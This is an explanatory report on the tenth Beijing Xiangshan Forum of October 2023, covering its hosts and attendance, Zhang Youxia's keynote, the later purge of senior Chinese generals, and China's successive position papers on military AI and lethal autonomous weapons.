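# The Tenth Beijing Xiangshan Forum (October 2023) and Its Discussion of Military AI

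## What is the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, and who came in October 2023?

The tenth Beijing Xiangshan Forum was a defence and security conference held in the Chinese capital from 29 to 31 October 2023. It matters to the study of military AI governance because it brought serving Chinese officers together with official delegations from most of the world, eleven days after President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles for governing AI. The day after the forum closed, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China had accepted an invitation to the summit, as The China Project's *The China Agenda for October 30–November 5* (2023) noted.

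### The institution and its hosts

The forum began in 2006 as a small meeting of scholars, held every two years. The first one had 24 delegates from 12 countries, according to *China, Soft Power & Multilateralism* (Racicot, Simpson and MacDonald, 2025), a study for a Canadian defence institute. Diplomats call this kind of gathering Track 2, which means that the participants are academics, journalists and former officials, and any serving officials attend in a private capacity. Track 1 refers to official meetings between governments. In 2014 the organisers turned Xiangshan into a Track 1.5 dialogue, which mixes serving officials with scholars and retired officers, and attendance rose sixfold.

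The forum also became annual with its fifth edition, in 2014. Racicot and colleagues give 2015 instead, presumably because that was the first time one forum followed another within a year. The schedule slipped at least once, since the eighth edition was not held until October 2018, when the organisers also added "Beijing" to the front of the name. Participation has grown from just over 10 countries to more than 100, according to China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026). Feng and Li reported about 2,000 guests at the latest edition, in September 2026, in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* (2026).

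The China Association for Military Science and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies sponsor the forum. The association belongs to the Academy of Military Science, the research academy of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The institute is a state think tank, which China Brief's *The Xiangshan Forum and Emerging Themes in PRC Military Diplomacy* describes as an affiliate of the foreign ministry. News agencies often name the defence ministry as host, and the defence minister has usually acted as host at the event. However, the Central Military Commission, not the ministry, commands the PLA. Xi chairs the commission, which ranks above the ministry, and its vice chairmen are the country's most senior officers. The defence minister mostly conducts diplomacy with foreign militaries.

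People in the field generally expect an independent organisation to run a security conference, and Racicot and colleagues single out Xiangshan as an exception. An official Chinese speech at the forum is therefore good evidence of what the Chinese military wants foreigners to hear, but a lack of objections from the audience is much weaker evidence that the foreigners agreed.

Xiangshan is usually compared with the Shangri-La Dialogue, which the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank based in London, holds every year in Singapore. Shangri-La draws more senior participants, including Western defence ministers, and China receives as much criticism there as it gives. In 2024, for instance, the president of the Philippines denounced Chinese conduct in the South China Sea, and Ukraine's president denounced Chinese support for Russia's war. Xiangshan attracts fewer critics of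 China, and Racicot and colleagues argue that this self-selection lets Beijing steer the discussion and foster "an illusion of consensus". In 2019 a Chinese official made a similar complaint about the forums in Munich and Singapore, telling the state-run Global Times, in remarks quoted by China Brief, that the West dominates them and that many non-Western countries cannot voice their grievances there.

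Xiangshan long had a reputation for being staid and scripted. Choong (2025), in *What Xiangshan's progress tells us about Chinese power*, thinks it has started to outgrow this, because at the 2025 forum American and Chinese scholars clashed openly and Ukraine's defence attaché walked out while a Russian minister spoke. China has meanwhile shown less interest in the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, sending only low-level delegations in 2025 and 2026, according to The Tribune's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026).

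The forum also has a commercial side. RSIS's *The Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, a commentary by a participant in the 2018 forum, describes a trip for selected delegates, including some ministers, to the exhibition centre of NORINCO, which supplies more than 80 per cent of the Chinese army's weapon systems. Artificial intelligence had come up at the forum before 2023. According to the same commentary, Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, raised it in the opening plenary in 2018.

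### The gap between 2019 and 2023

The ninth forum met in October 2019. By Chinese media's count, more than 1,300 people and 76 official delegations attended. The pandemic delayed the tenth forum until October 2023. In each of the three years between, the organisers held only a small expert meeting under the forum's name, mostly online, so several accounts call the 2023 meeting the first since 2019.

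- On 1 and 2 December 2020 they held a video seminar, with a physical venue in Beijing and foreign speakers on screen. Shao, Wei and Wang (2020), in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum Video Workshops kick off*, put the invitation list at 32 experts from 12 countries, among them the American political scientist Joseph Nye.
- On 25 and 26 October 2021 more than 50 scholars from over 20 countries and international organisations joined a webinar with six panels, according to Zhang (2021), in *Experts seek ways for countries to enhance mutual trust, consensus*. The president of the PLA's Academy of Military Science opened it. Two researchers from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke on a panel about strategic stability, as SIPRI (2021) recorded.
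- On 1 and 2 December 2022 there was another webinar. More than 40 experts from 14 countries and one international organisation had signed up a week beforehand, by the defence ministry's count in Xinhua's *Beijing Xiangshan Forum Webinar to highlight Global Security Initiative* (2022). Foreign military attachés and reporters could put questions to the speakers, who included Graham Allison of Harvard, as Li (2022), in *IISS President Yu Tiejun Attended 2022 Beijing Xiangshan Forum Webinar*, described.

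None of these counted as a numbered edition, and none had the ministers and official delegations that make the forum a Track 1.5 event. The October 2023 meeting was the first full forum since 2019, and the first since then for which foreign delegations travelled to Beijing. Chinese and foreign experts had continued to talk a good deal in the meantime, but contact between officials had stopped.

### The programme and the Global Security Initiative

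The forum met at the Beijing International Convention Center under the theme "Common Security, Lasting Peace". Panels began on Sunday 29 October and the formal opening followed on Monday. The fullest outline of the programme is in China Daily's *每日一词∣北京香山论坛 Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2023), a bilingual explainer, which lists four plenary sessions. In translation their titles are:

- Major-country responsibility and global security cooperation
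- The role of developing countries in global security
- Asia-Pacific security architecture: present and future
- Regional security and development: paths and goals

Eight smaller parallel sessions and several special events ran alongside the plenaries, including a seminar for young Chinese and foreign officers and scholars. Japanese, French and American experts spoke on the panel of a parallel session about security in Northeast Asia. That evening, nearly twenty Chinese and foreign experts met behind closed doors to discuss how China and the United States might manage a crisis, according to Chen (2023), in *President Yu Tiejun Present at the 10th Beijing Xiangshan Forum*. At a symposium on Sun Tzu's *The Art of War*, speakers emphasized his advice to avoid fighting. Artificial intelligence also had a session, though little of what people said in it is public. A retired Russian general who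 attended told the PIR Center (2023), a Moscow think tank, that the agenda had covered roughly all the "pain points" of the day, including Ukraine and the Middle East.

The theme came from the Global Security Initiative, a statement of principles for international security that Xi put forward on 21 April 2022. A foreign ministry speech at the forum, published as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Jointly Implementing the Global Security Initiative For Lasting Peace and Security* (2023), set out its content as six commitments:

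1. to security that is common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable;
2. to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries, and so to non-interference in their internal affairs;
3. to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter;
4. to taking every country's legitimate security concerns seriously;
5. to settling disputes through dialogue;
6. to security in both traditional fields, such as arms control, and newer ones, such as cybersecurity.

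"Common security" is the first half of the forum's theme and the idea that connects the items on the list. The speech explained it through the principle of indivisible security, which holds that no country can be safe if its safety makes others less safe. Military alliances protect their members partly by worrying other countries, so a state that feels threatened by an alliance can invoke the principle against it. The speech made much the same objection when it rejected "bloc politics" and exclusive groupings, without naming the United States.

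China's February 2023 concept paper for the initiative listed artificial intelligence among its 20 priorities for cooperation. The speech cited the new Global AI Governance Initiative as an example of China leading on an emerging security problem. Chinese diplomats at the forum were thus presenting AI governance as part of a wider security programme.

Accounts differ on how far that programme is meant to go. In its speech, the ministry denied any wish to reshape the existing security order, but it also listed reform of global security governance among China's four tasks for the future. China Brief had argued in 2019 that the forum served a plan to build an alternative order in Asia with China at the centre. It noted, among other things, that the slogan of that year's forum referred to "building" peace in Chinese but "preserving" it in the official English version. This is weak evidence, since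 the same slogan also called for maintaining the international order. The text of the initiative is stronger evidence, because it openly calls for reform and objects to the alliances that partly support the present order in Asia.

### Who came

Attendance figures vary, mostly because people were counting different things. China Daily reported the official opening-day figures as 99 delegations, 19 defence ministers, 14 chiefs of defence forces and more than 1,800 participants in total. Some accounts give 22 ministers instead, a number that comes from a briefing before the forum. Jiang (2023), in *US delegation to attend global security forum in Beijing*, reported that as of 23 October the organisers had confirmed 22 senior officials "at the defense-minister level or above". That category is wider than defence ministers, and the count was of people who had registered, not those who had arrived.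 Either difference could explain the gap of three. The figure's meaning changed as others repeated it, and Yang (2023), in *Analysis of the 10th Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*, a Taiwanese assessment, gives it as 22 ministers of defence. Nineteen is the better figure for defence ministers who attended.

The total of 1,800 also needs some care. Yang says it included a little over 700 delegates and observers, while the PIR Center wrote of nearly 500 guests, perhaps counting only foreigners. The 99 delegations included some from international organisations, of which Yang counts six, so they did not represent 99 countries. NCUSCR (2023), an American committee on relations with China, mentioned delegates from "over 40 countries", which looks too low because the organisers had registered experts alone from more than 50 countries and regions. Both the number of delegations and the total attendance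 were roughly a third higher than the comparable figures for 2019.

The American delegation got the most attention before the forum. China had frozen military exchanges with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and Associated Press' *China and the US appear to restart military talks* (2023) treated the Pentagon's decision to send anyone as a sign of a thaw. The Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, which is a working-level post. The Washington Times (2023) called her "a relatively low-level official", and she ranked one step below the deputy assistant secretaries of defence who led the American delegations in 2019 and 2024. Yang thought China was disappointed not to get the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

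Her only publicly reported contact with the hosts was a short conversation on 30 October with Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman. Wu did not disclose what they discussed, but afterwards urged Washington to take practical steps towards a "favorable atmosphere" for military exchanges (Zhao, 2023, *PLA spokesman urges US to build 'favorable atmosphere' for both militaries*). Chad Sbragia, who had led the 2019 delegation as deputy assistant secretary, returned as a private researcher. He told Reuters that the United States should not "cede the space to others", in a report carried by VOA (*China, Russia Take Aim at US at Chinese Military Forum*, 2023). Many other Western governments stayed away or sent junior people.

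Russia sent its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, who warned that Western support for Ukraine risked a direct clash between nuclear powers. Saudi Arabia and Iran had both confirmed official delegations. The evidence that Ukraine and Israel took part is weaker. It comes from an opinion piece in The Manila Times, which listed representatives of Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Arab countries among those present. Yang adds that China tried to offer the forum as a place for the warring sides to talk, but reports no resulting talks.

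The guest list is poor evidence for Wu's claim to Chinese media that the turnout proved most countries supported China's ideas about security. Sbragia said the Americans were there to listen, and a country at war may well send someone simply because its enemy will attend. Closer ties were more visible in the side meetings. China had no defence minister at the time, and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, received the defence ministers of Laos, Mongolia, Myanmar, East Timor, Belarus and Russia.

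## Why did Zhang Youxia give the keynote, and what did he say?

Zhang gave the keynote because General Li Shangfu, the defence minister who would normally have given it, had lost his job six days earlier. Li became defence minister in March 2023 and last appeared in public on 29 August, at a security conference with African officials in Beijing. On 24 October the standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, dismissed him as defence minister and as a state councillor, a senior cabinet rank. Germany's international broadcaster, DW (2023), noted that Beijing gave no explanation and named no successor. The post stayed empty until 29 December, when the same committee appointed Admiral Dong Jun, a former commander of the navy.

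Li also lost his seat on the state Central Military Commission. The commission is nominally two bodies, one belonging to the Communist Party and one to the state, with practically the same members, and the legislature controls only the state one. In *Analysis of the 10th Xiangshan Forum in Beijing*, Yang therefore expected a delay, since the party would have to strip Li of his party posts at a plenum, a full meeting of its Central Committee, before anyone could replace him. But Beijing appointed Dong more than six months before the July 2024 plenum, which confirmed Li's expulsion from the party.

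### What the vacancy changed

The defence minister usually delivers the forum's keynote, as The China Project's *Chinese military leaders talk tough on U.S. and Taiwan* pointed out, and receives the visiting delegations. Losing him days before the opening was awkward for the hosts, but Zhang could still speak to the guests for the PLA, since the minister's job is mainly diplomatic and Zhang outranked any minister. He was the senior of the commission's two vice chairmen and sat on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body of about two dozen people.

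Zhang also gave the opening remarks at the dinner on 29 October, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Minister for Defence Attends the 10th Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (2023). He might well have done so even if China had had a defence minister at the time. He addressed the forum's welcome banquet in September 2025, when the post was filled again, according to China Daily's *Senior military official calls for greater contributions to world peace, universal security* (2025). Because the post was vacant in 2023, he also gave the keynote and held more meetings. Yang adds that the other vice chairman, General He Weidong, received Vietnam's defence minister, and that General Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's Joint Staff Department, attended the opening ceremony.

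Li's departure also removed an obstacle to military talks between Beijing and Washington. The United States had sanctioned Li in September 2018, when he ran the PLA's weapons procurement, over purchases of Russian fighter jets and missile equipment. After he became minister, American officials argued that the sanctions did not prevent him from meeting the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. China wanted them lifted first, and in May 2023 it turned down a meeting in Singapore. The two men shook hands at a dinner there in June but held no talks. According to DW, the two militaries had no high-level contact between Li's appointment in March and the forum.

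Yang predicted that this obstacle would disappear with a new minister, and it did. Austin spoke to Dong by video in April 2024 and met him in Singapore on 31 May. But nothing suggests that Beijing dismissed Li to remove the obstacle, and a court later convicted him of bribery.

### The speech of 30 October

According to Xinhua's summary of the keynote, carried in CGTN's *10th Xiangshan Forum formally opens in Beijing* (2023), the Chinese armed forces wanted to work with other countries to deepen mutual trust, improve the "security architecture" (the alliances, treaties and forums through which states manage their security), enhance security governance and promote cooperation. These aims are vague enough for almost any defence official to use, but two longer accounts in China Daily give more detail on what Zhang said about them.

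On trust, he argued that mutual respect has to come first. As Jiang (2023), in *Mutual trust highlighted at security forum*, reported, he wanted countries to respect four things about each other:

- sovereignty and territorial integrity
- core interests and major concerns
- the development path and social system that each people has chosen
- reasonable security concerns

Zhang also listed four things no country should do: impose its will on others, put its interests above theirs, build its security on their insecurity, and deliberately provoke them on major sensitive issues. Much of this comes from the Global Security Initiative, which he praised by name.

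Zhang's list partly favours China, because Beijing calls Taiwan the core of its core interests, and a government that agreed to respect those interests would largely be accepting China's position on Taiwan. The items can also conflict, and Zhang offered no rule for deciding between them. Ukraine could appeal to territorial integrity, for example, while Russia has justified its war partly by its security concerns about NATO.

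Zhang's remarks on security architecture mostly attacked how other countries approach it. *CMC vice-chairman criticizes bloc politics and unilateralism* (Jiang, 2023) reports that he blamed certain states for bringing "war clouds and humanitarian disasters" to the world through bloc politics. He accused them of meddling in other countries' affairs and instigating "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that Beijing regards as Western plots, and warned against strategic misjudgements. Zhang named nobody, but The China Project took his reference to a "certain country" that interferes in Asia to mean the United States, and it is hard to see who else he could have meant.

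The passages on governance and cooperation were more practical. He asked countries to respond together to energy and food crises and to disrupted supply chains. He said China would take an active part in peacekeeping, arms control, counterterrorism and work on climate change, and in writing global security rules. He cited military exchanges with more than 150 countries and important trade with more than 140 as proof of good faith. We learn little from the first figure, because an exchange can be anything from a joint exercise to a courtesy visit.

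How harsh Zhang sounds on Taiwan depends partly on the translation. In the Chinese wording DW printed, he said the armed forces would never agree to anyone splitting Taiwan from China and would never go soft on those who tried. CGTN reported that they would "resolutely" reject and deter any such attempt. Global Times' *Senior military leaders vow to be relentless on Taiwan's separation attempts* (2023) used the strongest English of the three, as its headline suggests.

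Zhang also spoke of developing and deepening defence ties with the United States, according to The China Project. This was his friendliest remark toward Washington and got much of the attention abroad, but the English-language accounts in CGTN, China Daily and Global Times left it out. Their editors may have thought it routine or preferred to lead with Taiwan.

In the published accounts, Zhang does not mention artificial intelligence. The nearest he came was a promise to strengthen communication on "security issues in emerging fields", a phrase that could cover AI along with cyberspace and outer space. These accounts are summaries, so they may have left out a brief mention of AI. Anything longer seems unlikely to have gone unreported, because Xi had announced the Global AI Governance Initiative only twelve days before and state media had an obvious reason to report such remarks. Yang records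 Zhang promoting three of Xi's other initiatives, on development, security and civilization, but not the one on AI.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did mention it in a speech the next day. Civilian agencies were also handling the subject elsewhere. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, a briefing from the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, noted that the Cyberspace Administration had released the initiative, while a vice minister of science and technology led the delegation to Bletchley Park. MERICS saw this as the start of a competition between Chinese bureaucracies over AI diplomacy. The PLA may have left the topic to others. Whatever the reason, the keynote doesn't show what China's generals thought about AI in weapons.

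### Détente or a harder line?

Foreign observers disagreed about which part of the speech mattered. The German news service Table.Media called Zhang's address a signal of détente towards Washington in its article *China talks with the US military again* (2023). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told The China Project that she saw several signs that Beijing was willing to reopen military channels, and that she expected Biden and Xi to agree on this when they met in November. Helena Legarda of MERICS also welcomed the signal but was more cautious about the outcome, since a deal might depend on harder questions such as Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

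Yang thought Beijing wanted to keep working-level contact with the US military, but he was struck more by the tone on Taiwan, which he judged much tougher than in the past. The best evidence for this came from Lieutenant General He Lei, a former vice president of the Academy of Military Science. He Lei told Global Times that if China were forced to fight over Taiwan, it would be "a just and legitimate war" to achieve reunification and crush foreign interference. He said the PLA would win with the fewest possible casualties, and that Taiwan's authorities, separatists and outside powers would bear all the responsibility for provoking the war. In a separate interview with the state broadcaster CGTN, quoted by The China Project, he demanded that the United States correct its behaviour on Taiwan and the South China Sea.

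These quotations are weaker evidence that China's tone had hardened than they appear. He Lei had left his post at the academy, and retired officers in China often speak more bluntly than serving ones. His threat was also conditional, and his claim that force would be lawful was not new, since China's legislature had authorised "non-peaceful means" against secession in 2005. Zhang's language was not unusually fierce either. In June 2022 Wei Fenghe, Li's predecessor as defence minister, had told the Shangri-La Dialogue that China would fight to the very end over Taiwan. According to The China Project, even He Lei hinted at future dialogue with his American counterparts.

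The prominence given to Russia is a better reason to doubt the talk of détente. MERICS described the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, as the guest of honour and took this as a sign that Beijing still saw the United States as its main rival. Besides warning of a clash between nuclear powers, Shoigu said that the United States and NATO still hoped to deprive Russia of "the will to resist". He blamed Western "escapades" for the world's worsening conflicts and presented Russia's relationship with China as a model that more and more countries found attractive.

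Shoigu spoke for Moscow, so Zhang's remarks to him are better evidence of what Beijing wanted. They were friendly but milder than Shoigu's. When the two met, Zhang said that China was ready to work with Russia to respond to security threats and maintain "global strategic balance and stability".

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the forum closed. They agreed to resume high-level military communication, regular talks between defence officials, and meetings on safety at sea. They also agreed to open telephone contact between theatre commanders and to hold government talks on the risks of AI. On 21 December General Charles Brown, the most senior American officer, spoke by video with Liu Zhenli, and defence officials from both countries met in Washington in January 2024.

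Glaser's forecast was therefore right, and China's threats over Taiwan did not mean that it would go on refusing contact. But China did not soften its position on Taiwan, and at the same meeting Xi pressed Biden to stop arming the island. Beijing had cut off the military talks in 2022 as a punishment, so it could restore them without conceding anything on Taiwan.

The keynote probably did little to bring about the agreement. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had met Biden in Washington in the days before the forum and worked on preparations for the summit. DW reported that the leader of the American delegation in Beijing left without formally meeting Chinese officials. Zhang was most likely announcing a direction that Xi had already chosen.

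### What became of the generals

Within three years the party had expelled Li, Zhang, He Weidong and Liu, starting with Li in June 2024. On 7 May 2026 a court sentenced Li to death for taking and offering bribes and Wei Fenghe to death for taking them, according to *La Justicia de China condena a muerte a dos exministros de Defensa* (2026), a Europa Press report published by Confirmado. Both sentences carry a reprieve, which in China usually means life in prison. Wei was defence minister when the forum met in 2018 and 2019.

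He Weidong dropped out of public view in March 2025. On 17 October the defence ministry announced that the party and the military had expelled him and eight other senior officers (Xinhua, *China expels 9 senior officials, former officials from CPC, military*, 2025).

Zhang's fall took most of 2026:

- On 24 January the defence ministry said that the party was investigating Zhang and Liu for suspected serious violations of discipline and law, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint's *China investigating senior military officials Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli, says defence ministry* (2026).
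- On 28 August both men lost their seats on the state Central Military Commission, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *China removes high-ranking officers Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli from key military body* (2026).
- On 21 September the Politburo approved the findings against them and the party expelled them. Their cases would go to military prosecutors, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).
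- On 29 October a plenum of the Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, Zhang's among them, as Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026) reported.

The investigators accused Zhang and Liu of forming cliques, being disloyal to the party and taking huge bribes in return for promotions. Outsiders cannot check any of this. Reuters noted in The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) that observers had long regarded Zhang as Xi's closest military ally, which makes the disloyalty charge the most surprising. Hürriyet Daily News cited analysts who think the purge is meant to clear the way for Xi to extend his rule at the 2027 party congress. Both corruption and politics could be behind the purge.

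None of the published charges concerns foreign policy, so they give no reason to treat the 2023 keynote as a private view that the PLA later abandoned. The purge has done more damage to personal contacts between the two militaries. Of the six generals who joined Xi on the party's military commission in October 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) names him as a vice chairman. Liu, whom Brown called when the two militaries began talking again, is awaiting military prosecution.

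## What was China's position on military AI when the forum met?

China had put its position on military AI in writing well before Zhang spoke. By October 2023 it wanted people to keep control of weapons, supported a treaty against a small class of autonomous weapons, and preferred to let each government regulate the rest. An autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Most of the detail comes from two papers from 2021 and 2022. The much more prominent Global AI Governance Initiative has one sentence on military use.

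### The 2021 position paper

On 13 December 2021 China submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called it China's first proposal on the subject and the first of its kind under the convention (Xinhua, 2021).

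The text is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). It covers eight subjects, from strategy to technical safety, and its more concrete requests are these:

- Countries, especially major ones, should be prudent with military AI and should not seek "absolute military advantage".
- Humans must control the relevant weapon systems, and governments should try to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time.
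- A human must always bear final responsibility, and operators need training.
- Governments should regulate military AI by tier and category, limit its spread, and avoid using immature technology that could cause serious harm.

China also asked governments to stop "overstretching the notion of national security" and to remove barriers in science and technology. This was most likely a complaint about American restrictions on technology exports, and China repeated it in later texts on AI.

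Two weeks later The Next Web, a technology news site, published a scathing review titled *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021). The reviewer wanted to know whether China intended to develop autonomous weapons, found nothing in the paper to stop it, and called the paper "gibberish". That is too harsh, since a weapon that people control and can suspend at any time is not fully autonomous. But China had not explained which weapons were "relevant" or what counted as control, and had not proposed any ban.

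### The 2022 working paper

China was more specific the following year in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it sent to the group of government experts that discusses these weapons under the convention. The UN issued the paper on 9 August.

China first narrowed the subject. It wanted the experts to concentrate on weapons that can kill autonomously, because autonomy in, say, a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern. It then proposed two categories of autonomous weapon, "unacceptable" ones to prohibit and "acceptable" ones to regulate. An unacceptable autonomous weapon has five basic characteristics:

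1. **Lethality.** It carries a sufficiently lethal payload.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

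How much this would ban depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. China introduced the list with "include but not limited to", which could suggest that the five are only examples. But the paragraph after the list proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics", which suggests that all five are required. If so, adding a sixth would make the ban narrower.

A drone that patrols an area, recognises enemy radars and destroys them without human approval is lethal and autonomous. But the ban would not cover it, because it attacks only radars, it does not learn as it flies, and its operator may be able to call it back. The ban would also not cover the same drone if it targeted soldiers.

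The fourth characteristic, killing regardless of target, considerably narrows the category. International humanitarian law, the law of war, already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so armies could not lawfully use such a weapon even without a new treaty. The third and fifth characteristics describe a machine that its own side can neither stop nor predict, which few commanders would want.

Some weapons also fit neither category. Acceptable weapons must always stay under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. A weapon that does not learn but that nobody can stop is therefore not acceptable, yet it does not have all five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. China did not explain how governments should treat such weapons.

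Seven European countries, including France and Germany, also wanted to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. But their ban would have covered lethal autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, even if the weapons did not learn or kill indiscriminately. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a disarmament group's bulletin on the talks, noted that countries were converging on two categories but still disagreed about what each should cover. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, would go further and ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

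### Does the definition spare China's own weapons?

The main criticism of the 2022 paper is that China offered to give up weapons nobody wants while the PLA develops the ones that matter. The PLA says it is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps commanders make decisions and helps weapons find and attack targets. Stokes (2024) told an American congressional commission that AI was central to China's plans for advancing its military power. The PLA aims to have largely completed its modernisation by 2035, its main target date. *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) cites recent Chinese articles on how AI is changing the balance between attack and defence and on what generative AI could do for future warfare.

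The critics are right about the effect of the definition. The ban would not cover swarms of attack drones that choose their own targets, as long as the drones discriminated between targets or someone could switch them off. China was fairly open about wanting the freedom to build such weapons, arguing in the paper that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". This shows that China meant to protect useful weapons as a class, though not that anyone drafted the five characteristics around a particular Chinese weapon.

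China replies in the same paper that acceptable weapons must still be regulated. They must comply with the law of war, including its rules of distinction (attack only military targets), proportionality (avoid excessive civilian harm) and precaution (take care to spare civilians). Their developers and users must receive thorough training, and humans must interact with the weapons throughout their life cycle.

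Read literally, these conditions would rule out some of the most useful autonomous weapons. Armies want autonomy partly so that a drone can keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link, but an operator who has lost contact with a drone cannot suspend it "at any time". China itself named reducing dependence on humans as a main purpose of autonomy.

However, nobody outside the country concerned would enforce a strict reading. China wanted each state to choose its own measures "based on their own national situation" and proposed no inspections or reporting. A government could decide for itself that a weapon was under human control because an officer had launched it. So the reply answers the charge that China wants no rules for these weapons, but it gives other countries little reason to rely on the rules.

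China deserves some credit for proposing a binding ban at all. It modelled the ban on the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a narrow but legally binding agreement that prohibits lasers specifically meant to blind people permanently and lets armies use others, for example to measure distances. Four years after China's proposal, there was still no equivalent for autonomous weapons. When governments agreed on further talks in November 2026, opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia left it unclear whether any new measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

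### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, in his keynote at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) the same day, presented it as part of China's effort to advance the Global Security Initiative and Xi's two other global initiatives, on development and civilization. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called it China's most comprehensive document on international AI governance to date.

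Most of the text, published as the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), concerns civilian AI. Its main provisions are:

- **Safety.** Developers should keep AI under human control and make it easier to explain and trace. Countries should test and manage AI according to its level of risk.
- **Sovereignty.** Companies and governments that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to spread disinformation or interfere in another country's affairs.
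- **Access.** All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. China opposed exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.
- **Misuse and ethics.** Countries should work together to keep AI from terrorists and organised criminals. They should also protect privacy, prevent discrimination and set up ethical reviews.
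- **International institutions.** Developing countries should have more say, and governments should discuss an international AI body within the United Nations.

The passage on access was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China the day before.

Only one sentence deals with military use. In it, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to the research, development and application of military AI. China had used nearly the same words in 2021, but it left out the more specific requests it made then, on absolute military advantage and on suspending weapons. The demand for human control covers AI in general, and China addressed it to research and development organisations rather than to armed forces.

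The initiative does not define military AI or mention autonomous weapons. China offered the whole list as suggestions, so it includes no binding duties and no means of verifying what countries do. The foreign ministry's 18 October summary of the initiative's "core components" left out the sentence on military AI. China had not withdrawn its earlier papers, so these omissions do not mean that it had abandoned the views in them.

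### The forum and the fortnight around it

The forum met during a busy fortnight for Chinese AI diplomacy, between Xi's announcement of the Global AI Governance Initiative and the Bletchley Park summit of 1 and 2 November. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on 20 October. China wrote to the United Nations about the initiative on 23 October, and the UN General Assembly (2023) issued the letter as a document dated 30 October.

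No published source shows that the organisers timed the forum to promote the initiative, and the previous two full forums had also met in October. The UN document has the same date as Zhang's keynote, but this looks like coincidence. Apart from timing, the only known link between the forum and the initiative is a brief mention of the initiative in the foreign ministry's speech there.

China promoted the initiative much more directly at Bletchley Park. China Daily reported that Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, introduced it to the opening plenary. According to Concordia AI, he called for stronger management of technological risks, human control of AI and a larger voice for developing countries. The delegation also planned bilateral talks, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union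 in signing the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. But the summit was mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, and the published accounts of Wu's remarks contain nothing new on weapons.

### What changed by 2026

In April 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered a UN request for governments' views on military AI with *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). China again asked major powers not to seek absolute military advantage, and it repeated that humans must bear final responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under control. It now organised these ideas around the slogan "people-centered approach in military applications of AI" and invited other countries to discuss the concept.

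China did not repeat two of the more precise parts of its earlier position: the distinction between unacceptable and acceptable weapons, and the view that humans should be able to suspend a weapon at any time. It cited the 2021 paper and the Global AI Governance Initiative as its record on the subject, but not the 2022 paper.

China (2025) omitted the distinction again in a new working paper it sent to the members of the weapons convention in November 2025. This omission is more surprising, because China described the convention as the most appropriate forum for discussing lethal autonomous weapons. It also named its 2021 paper and another on AI ethics, which Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance* (2022) reported it had submitted in November 2022. Still, it named them only as examples of its earlier proposals, and much of the new paper was about landmines. China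 may have stopped promoting the two categories, but it has not publicly renounced them.

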